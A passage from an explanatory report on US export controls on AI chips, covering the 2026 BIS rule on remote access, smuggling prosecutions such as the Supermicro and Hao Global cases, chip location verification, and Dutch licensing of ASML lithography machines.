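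CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) calls renting chips abroad a loophole, which suggests an oversight, but BIS had twice stated its position on cloud computing in writing.

### Section 744.24

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. It does not define rental as an export, so Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. The section seems not to cover a data centre in Virginia that rents to a Chinese company, because nobody exports those chips or transfers them abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would address remote access in ECRA itself.

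The requirement applies when the exporter has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips in this way. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer it if the exporter deliberately avoided finding out. Suppose a distributor sells 5,000 chips to a three-month-old Malaysian company whose only customer is a Chinese AI developer. The distributor cannot protect itself by not asking who the customer is. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' owners, including indirect ones.

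The rule treats a customer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Beijing company's Irish subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese, but a start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent seems not to. The same test covers companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries. BIS applies the restriction to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries. The section also covers indirect access, so it still applies if the Chinese customer rents the chips through a reseller.

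A licence is required once the computing power supplied to such customers exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by spreading one cluster over two buildings. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies", so it is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. If a data centre has ten Chinese tenants that each rent 100 H100s, they exceed the limit only when counted together, and a cautious operator would count them that way.

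Later changes of use also count, because the EAR treats a new end use for an item within the same foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves the item. If a Thai data centre buys chips for local banks and two years later leases them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence for the lease. This holds even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

The EAR often exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Section 744.24 removes this exemption, called the *de minimis* rule, so a Taiwanese manufacturer cannot avoid the control on American chips by building them into its own servers.

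BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that users of an app see next. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The exception favours China's social media and shopping companies, some of which also build language models and could use the same chips for that.

Data centres that provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case. The regulatory time limits for a disputed application also total 90 days, excluding any pauses, so an operator who applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

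### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of them (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The number varies with the chip:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

To see what a developer could do with 760 H100s, take a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the short-lived 2025 control on model weights began to apply. Each H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the cluster achieves 40% of its maximum:

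- Maximum speed: 760 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second
- Speed at 40%: about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second
- Time needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

Newer chips would not change the result much, because the threshold is measured in TPP and a faster chip uses up more of it. Training with 8-bit numbers would change it more, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on them as on 16-bit numbers, with the same TPP. A developer who could train entirely in 8 bits would need a little over five years.

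At the same 40% utilization, a smaller training run of 10^25 operations would take just over a year, and one of 10^24 less than six weeks. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which would take 760 H800s about five months. The threshold rules out training frontier models on unlicensed rented chips, but it still allows companies to run experiments, adapt existing models, and train models like V3, which impressed the industry two years ago.

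The threshold also measures how fast the chips can calculate, not how much total work they do. Renting 700 H100s for two years provides almost five times as many chip-hours as renting 5,000 for three weeks, but only the shorter rental exceeds the threshold.

A developer could also rent 700 H100s at each of ten unrelated data centres. Slow links between distant sites would make this a poor way to train one large model, but it would work well for answering users' questions because each site can run its own copy. BIS wrote that the rule is meant to cover running advanced models as well as training them, but the threshold is much less restrictive for running them.

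The section covers chips in 3A090, except separately sold high-bandwidth memory, and computers that contain those chips. The H20 falls just below 3A090's limits, so it isn't covered, and a data centre in Malaysia could apparently rent out any number of H20s for running models.

### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS believes these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

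Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Section 744.24 still applies to these companies, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence but needs one to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese developer.

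This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. If an American company and a Malaysian company build identical data centres next to each other to serve only Malaysian hospitals, only the Malaysian company has to wait for a licence. The distinction makes some sense as a security measure, since American officials can more easily question and punish a company based in Seattle than one in Kuala Lumpur. But the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of how carefully it checks its customers.

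The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement for chips and its control on model weights. Most other countries therefore no longer face the prospect of needing licences, but licence requirements remain for countries that already faced them before 2025. The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on foreign chip designers.

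### The dispute over earlier rentals

Some data centres rented thousands of chips to Chinese companies before November 2026, and it is unclear whether they broke the law. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about the legal status of such deployments as "significant but contestable". According to Wiley, American export controls did not previously stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would have required a licence, which supports the operators.

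BIS's May 2026 guidance describes the 2023 requirement as applying to chips that are "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and much may depend on the word "for". If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 chips to fill a building that a Chinese developer had leased in full, BIS could argue that the chips were for the Chinese developer from the start, even though the Malaysian company owned them.

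The Malaysian company could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. It could also cite the May guidance, which let bona fide data centre operators keep using their chips if they otherwise complied with the EAR. And it could ask why BIS needed a new rule if such rentals were already illegal. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which helps the company's case because an extension covers something the old controls did not.

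The operators seem to have the better argument for ordinary cloud services with many customers, but a weaker one for a building they filled with chips for a single Chinese tenant. At $30,000 a chip, the 10,000 chips would be worth $300 million, and the maximum civil penalty for exporting them without a licence would be $600 million.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS (2026) said in its press release that officials at the National Security Council and the Treasury had directed the work on the rule and written its text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan they had never before seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

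The arrangement is unusual but probably lawful. ECRA gives the basic power over exports to the President, whom the National Security Council serves, and BIS issued the rule under its own name. Another agency's role might weaken BIS's defence in an ordinary rulemaking case, but ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act leaves challengers little opportunity to raise it. Problems are more likely to be practical, because BIS staff will have to interpret a rule that other officials drafted and decide licence applications under it.

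The Commerce Department was under pressure to act. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested the rule could help the department answer its critics. The release also came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia amid scrutiny of its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips.

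### Reactions in Asia

Singapore's government responded on 16 November by defending the country's reputation. It said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

Malaysia has more to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021, and cites analysts who warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre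 projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, and that it was investigating alleged re-exports of chips. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for more guidance and support for companies that now face the licensing process.

By December the government's tone had changed. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Accepting the rule for American companies has little effect on Malaysia, because those companies are exempt from the five-country requirement. The rule mostly affects the other investors, and Malaysia cannot exempt them. The licence requirement is American law and applies to the chips, so a data centre that ignores it risks losing its supply, whatever Malaysian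 law allows. On 6 December Anwar called the matter quite worrying but under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

The rule's effect on Chinese companies depends partly on the January decision to allow H200 sales. A Chinese company that wants 5,000 H200s can now seek to buy them under an export licence or rent them from a licensed data centre in Malaysia, and BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case. Renting leaves the US government with more control, because a data centre can cut off a tenant within minutes if a licence expires or relations worsen, whereas the government cannot recall chips already in China. If BIS approved sales more readily than rentals, it would push Chinese companies towards buying, which is harder to reverse.

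### What enforcement would have to detect

Smuggled chips are missing from where they should be, but illegally rented chips may all be in their racks when an inspector visits the data centre, with serial numbers that match the export records. The evidence of an illegal rental is in contracts, invoices, company registers and network logs, and most of it is abroad.

Investigators first have to identify the customer. A Chinese developer can rent through a reseller, or through a new company in a third country whose registered owner is a local lawyer. Payment records and the origin of network traffic may reveal the developer's involvement, but traffic can pass through intermediate servers and the developer's engineers can work from Singapore.

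They then have to measure how much computing power that customer gets. This is manageable for one tenant in one building, but hard if several apparently unrelated tenants act for the same developer, or if an operator claims that two data centres with a fast connection between them are not linked.

The recommender exception also requires providers to know what the chips are calculating. Providers often rent out whole servers and cannot see the software that tenants run on them. A company with a large video app could say that its cluster runs a recommender system and also use it to train a language model. Power use and traffic between chips might indicate the training, but neither would be conclusive, and BIS would have to persuade data centres to record them.

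Because a data centre can change tenants at any time, a check at the time of export is weak evidence of who will be using the chips a year later. BIS has few officials abroad, so it will depend heavily on the operators' own checks and on former employees or competitors who report violations. Its strongest leverage is future supply, since an operator that wants the next generation of chips will want to avoid an export ban. That leverage is weaker against a company set up to serve one Chinese customer with one batch of chips. BIS would then need help from the host government, which may explain why the rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips.

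## Smuggled chips and how cases are brought

Some Chinese buyers get restricted chips by smuggling rather than renting. By mid-November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). Some have pleaded guilty, while others deny the charges or have not yet faced trial.

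### Operation Gatekeeper

Between October 2024 and May 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in violation of US export law. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. That December, the Department of Justice announced the pleas, along with charges against two other men, under the name Operation Gatekeeper in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

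The federal prosecutor in Houston called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets (KEDT, 2025). More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund its purchases. Hsu bought thousands of the chips from the computer maker Lenovo, according to The Wire China. The Justice Department's announcement did not accuse Lenovo of wrongdoing. Hsu and others then falsified the shipping papers, misstating what the goods were and who would receive them.

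The chips left for China and Hong Kong from the United States. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but that this scheme operated where law enforcement is much more active. He wondered how many similar schemes there were.

The charges against the other two men were unproven when the department announced them. Prosecutors say that associates of Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, bought Nvidia chips through middlemen who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries where exports need no licence. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the contents as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly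 recruited people to inspect the mislabelled chips, agreed to tell them not to mention China, and discussed a cover story to get detained goods released.

Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate ECRA, and Gong up to 10 for conspiring to smuggle. Both were in custody in December 2025. Hsu also faces up to 10 years on the smuggling charge, but he agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court had scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

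Prosecutors presented the case to the press on 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Trump's announcement weakened the argument that the H200 was too dangerous for China to have, but it did not help Hsu legally, because his crime was exporting the chips without a licence.

### The Supermicro servers

A larger case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro confirmed that the men were associated with it and that it was not a defendant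 (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its Taiwanese facilities and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025.

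At the time, many Southeast Asian companies without a Chinese parent could buy such servers without an American licence, so the false paperwork about the buyer only had to convince Supermicro's compliance staff that Company-1 would keep the servers. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for four countries in the region, so officials can examine a buyer like Company-1 before anything ships, although the buyer could submit the same false documents with its application.

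The conspirators allegedly deceived inspectors with dummy servers, which were non-working replicas of the real machines. They had thousands of them and displayed some in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025. They later used some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies.

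Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Three match the original charges of conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and the fourth concerns obstruction of justice. His plea does not establish anyone else's guilt, and Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw's trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that might matter to the defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

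A third case follows a similar route on a smaller scale. In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Lui allegedly sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with false documents about their users (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Two Malaysian shipping companies paid his firm more than $176 million in ten months. Payments that large to a computer seller look suspicious because shipping companies normally charge for moving goods. Lui faces charges of export conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

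### How investigators build a case

Cases can begin with a tip from an employee or competitor, a suspicious payment, or a mismatch in shipping data. American exporters must file an electronic declaration for most shipments worth more than $2,500, listing the goods, their value and the recipient. If a company with no history in the trade declares ten pallets of generic computer parts but insures them for $20 million, an analyst has reason to have the shipment inspected.

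The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, shows how a case can develop. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The two departments had announced no charges against Megaspeed by 17 November 2026, and the company denies wrongdoing.

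The June visit was an end-use check, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are at the declared location and being used as promised. BIS has no police powers in Singapore, so it depends on the host government. The Supermicro case shows how a buyer can defeat such a check. An inspector who only compares serial numbers on boxes with a list will pass a convincing dummy, and opening and switching on every machine may not be practical. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions one inspection that involved 2,107 servers. Testing a random sample would be more manageable. If half of the servers were dummies, switching on ten chosen at random would expose the fraud about 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5^10).

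BIS agents know the control list and the licensing records, but they often work with other agencies. In Operation Gatekeeper they worked with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, whose agents enforce customs law and can search and detain outgoing cargo. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The local US attorney's office usually handles a case with the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, a specialist Justice Department unit in Washington.

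Prosecutors can start a case with a criminal complaint, in which an agent sets out the evidence under oath, or ask a grand jury for an indictment. They often keep the first steps secret. Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, but the court papers stayed sealed until after agents arrested Yuan and Gong in late November and early December. His cooperation may have helped investigators reach the other two, although the department did not say so.

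### What a crime requires

Breaking export rules is a crime under ECRA only if the person does so "willfully". In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that this word generally requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that the defendant knew which law it broke. Federal appeals courts have applied the same standard to exports, so prosecutors do not have to show that a smuggler knew of ECCN 3A090 or could calculate a chip's TPP.

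Prosecutors rarely have a confession at the start, so they rely on evidence of concealment. An exporter who misreads the control list might ship H200s to Shanghai by mistake, but has no reason to replace the Nvidia labels with a fake brand. A jury that believes the evidence about the hair dryer and the dummy servers can easily conclude that the people involved knew they were breaking the law.

The standard is harder to meet against companies further up the supply chain. If a server maker sells 500 machines to a Malaysian firm that later sends them to China, the server maker is not guilty merely because it should have asked more questions. Prosecutors can, however, rely on wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court described in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Wilful blindness requires more than carelessness or recklessness. The defendant must have believed that a fact was very likely true and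 taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

A company can also be criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their jobs, if they act at least partly for its benefit. This rule could expose Supermicro to charges, since the alleged scheme increased its sales and involved a co-founder. But prosecutors have not charged the company, and they say the defendants deceived its compliance staff.

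### Cadence and civil penalties

In a civil case, BIS does not have to prove wilfulness. It can send the company a charging letter and take the case to an administrative judge, but most companies settle first. Nobody can be imprisoned under a settlement, but BIS can reach one without proving its case to a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, faced both civil and criminal penalties. From 2015 to 2021 it supplied design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List over supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons research. The university placed its orders under the name Central South CAD Center. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million and to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case. After credits between the two cases, it owed more than $140 million in total.

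The criminal case depended on evidence of what employees knew. Cadence's head of sales in China had told colleagues to use the cover name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Without such evidence, BIS could still have penalised the exports, but prosecutors would have struggled to prove a crime.

Civil settlements work best against companies like Cadence, which have assets, American customers and a reputation to protect. A shell company such as Hao Global can close when the investigation begins. BIS can fine it but may have nothing to collect, so arresting the people behind it is a stronger deterrent.

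### What Nvidia knew

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this and had never publicly acknowledged it before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the smuggling happened far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

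In March, senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's earlier denials had misled officials and influenced their decisions to license chips for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

Senators also pressed Huang on Megaspeed. He testified that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating the company. Nvidia's staff later tried to examine chips it had shipped to Megaspeed, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months before installation. The staff came to believe that Megaspeed did not want them to look at all the boxes. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

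So at least five months passed between Huang learning of the investigation and the ban on sales. An investigation is not proof of diversion, so Nvidia could lawfully have kept selling if it had no other warning signs. Whether any sales in those months were lawful could depend on what the government told Nvidia at the time. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia.

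On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). This is significant because the department can demand documents that journalists and senators have not seen. But the investigation of Megaspeed was still open, and the statement does not rule out later charges. Two weeks earlier, in a letter organised by an AI policy advocacy group, 15 national security and AI policy specialists had asked the department to find out whether Nvidia "deliberately blinded itself" to violations (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

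In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager they described as the central figure, over the sale of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). If the allegation is true, some of the smuggling was closer to Nvidia than Huang suggested, though it would not show that the manager's superiors in California knew.

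### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from indirect evidence. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. It used public evidence such as press reports about smuggling networks and resellers. The wide range is more informative than the median because resellers may exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice, while the most careful smugglers never appear in the press.

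Using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, the *Financial Times* found in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That figure may overlap with the $510 million in the Supermicro indictment, which covers part of the same period.

Court cases provide another check. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the cost per chip was about $35,000, including the rest of the server. The same price gives a rough number of chips for each case:

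| Case | Period | Value | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global (admitted, includes attempts) | October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million | 4,500 |
| Lui (alleged) | 2023 to 2024 | $300 million | 8,500 |
| Supermicro servers sent to China (alleged) | Late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 14,500 |
| All of Company-1's purchases (alleged) | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion | 71,000 |

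The last row includes the one above it. Prosecutors have not said that every server Company-1 bought went to China. Newer chips cost more, so the true numbers would be lower, although Hsu's would be higher because he sold chips without servers. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" in the Supermicro case, but $510 million would buy about 1,800 at Lui's price, so the servers may have cost more or the official may have been imprecise.

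Even so, if most of Company-1's servers did reach China, one buyer could account for tens of thousands of chips over two years. That would make the bottom of the think tank's range look too low, although the purchases and the estimate cover different periods. The cases cannot establish an upper limit on smuggling, because they include only schemes investigators found. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling, better detection, or both.

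### Checking a chip's location

Governments could also ask the chips where they are. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which lets a chip prove its identity by signing a message. In a location check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time sets a limit on the chip's distance:

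Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres, or up to 600 if part of the signal travelled by radio at the full speed of light. Hainan, in China's far south, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China.

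A slow answer is much less informative. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be 4,000 kilometres away or across the street on a congested network. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The method therefore works well for confirming that a chip is near a trusted server, but poorly for proving that it is in China. It needs trusted servers close to the data centres, especially near the Chinese border in places such as northern Thailand.

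The check would have exposed the dummy servers, which had no working chips to sign anything. It would not have worked on chips that were switched off in boxes, as many of Megaspeed's were, so a government would have to decide how long a chip can go without responding before its owner must explain. A smuggler who extracted the key could have another machine respond from Singapore, though extracting it requires a sophisticated attack on the hardware. Like an inspector's visit, the check shows where a chip is but not who is renting it.

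Nvidia has objected to building government controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and "kill switches" would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. The objection is strongest against a mechanism that lets someone disable a chip remotely. A timing check doesn't require that ability, since the chip only has to sign a number. But the software that runs the check could have flaws, and foreign customers may not believe an American company's promise that the software does nothing else. Beijing's questions about the H20's security suggest that such distrust is a real commercial problem.

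Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, which helps to verify the identity and location of chips beyond its immediate customers. He added that some customers and countries might not accept it. Because the system is voluntary, it can help an honest data centre prove its compliance, but smugglers will leave it off. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks mandatory.

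## How the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and other partners apply controls

Besides smuggling or renting foreign-made chips, Chinese companies can make their own. To limit that production, Washington has to restrict chipmaking machines, many of which come from allied countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron, Screen and Nikon make other machines that advanced factories use. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's.

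American law covers some of these products under the foreign direct product rule or because they contain American parts. But US officials can't inspect a Dutch or Japanese factory on their own authority, and a foreign company that finds the American rules too burdensome can try to replace its American parts. If the company's own country requires a licence, its officials can inspect the factory, and the requirement applies whatever parts the machine contains.

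### The EUV machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had first considered blocking the sale themselves, but American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value, too little for the EAR to apply. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government instead, and White House officials showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report during a visit in July 2019. The licence had just expired, and the government did not renew it.

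The Netherlands needed no new law to restrict exports of EUV machines to China, because the machines were already on the European Union's list of dual-use items and ASML needed the government's approval to export one. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has nevertheless told ASML executives that one of its advanced machines may be operating in China. ASML denies it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Unnamed people familiar with the talks made the accusation public, without any evidence that outsiders could check. The machine would be hard to hide from ASML because it weighs more than 150 tonnes and needs regular parts and maintenance that only ASML supplies.

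### Licences for older lithography machines

Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are an older and more common type, and ASML has sold many of them to China. The best of them shine 193-nanometre light through a thin layer of water, which sharpens the image. A single exposure can print features as small as about 38 nanometres. To make finer ones, a factory exposes the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. This is slower and wastes more chips than EUV. However, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* describes even the older of these machines as suitable for 7-nanometre-class chips, such as Nvidia's A100.

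The shifted patterns have to line up, so a machine's usefulness for advanced chips depends heavily on how accurately it places one pattern on top of another. Engineers call the error "overlay". The Dutch licensing order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), named after the government gazette that carried it, uses overlay as one of two tests for DUV machines. The error must be 1.50 nanometres or less. The machine must also be able to print features of 45 nanometres or less, according to a standard formula:

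Smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens gathers, and is 1.35 for ASML's immersion machines. K is a factor for the difficulty of the printing process, and the EU and Dutch rules set it differently. The EU's common list also had a 45-nanometre limit, but it set K at 0.35. That gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so the machines were not controlled. The Dutch order sets K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres for the same machines, so they need a licence.

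The order took effect on 1 September 2023. ASML said the order covered the Twinscan NXT:2000i and later models, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*. It also covers certain machines that deposit or grow very thin layers of material, and related software and technology. The government expected 24 applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards. Each of these machines costs tens of millions of euros, so even a few refusals can block large sales.

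Export control of dual-use goods is mostly EU law, but Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state require licences for unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch order on chipmaking machines relies on this provision. Its explanatory note says that the machines can help make chips for advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and that officials need to check the user and the use beforehand. The note doesn't name China, and the licence requirement applies to every destination outside the EU.

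Dutch ministers have consistently cited national security as the reason for their country's export controls. According to a Reuters report carried by the American radio station KRRO, the controls began under pressure from the United States. Both can be true, but the timing suggests the pressure mattered, since the Netherlands acted within months of the American controls of October 2022.

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended the licence requirement to machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, as set out in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). This added ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i. The United States already claimed control over both models when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, under an October 2023 rule that applied however few American parts they contained. But that rule did not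 apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. By adding them to its own list, the Dutch government tightened its controls and took licensing decisions back from the United States. ASML told customers and investors that it would now apply to the Dutch government for licences instead.

The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says that officials assess each application separately and that the measure is not an export ban. For China, it may differ little from a ban on the newest machines. Bits&Chips expected refusals from the start, and at the beginning of 2024 ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of the company's most advanced DUV models.

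The controls have since moved partly to Brussels. On 15 November 2025 the EU added DUV machines with an overlay error of up to 1.50 nanometres to its common list, so that every member state must now license them. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed them from the Dutch list and kept the rest. The position in late 2026 is therefore as follows:

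| Machine | Test | Dutch licence required since | Whose list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Wavelength below 193 nm | Before 2019 | EU |
| NXT:2000i and later DUV models | Overlay error of 1.50 nm or less | September 2023 | EU since November 2025 |
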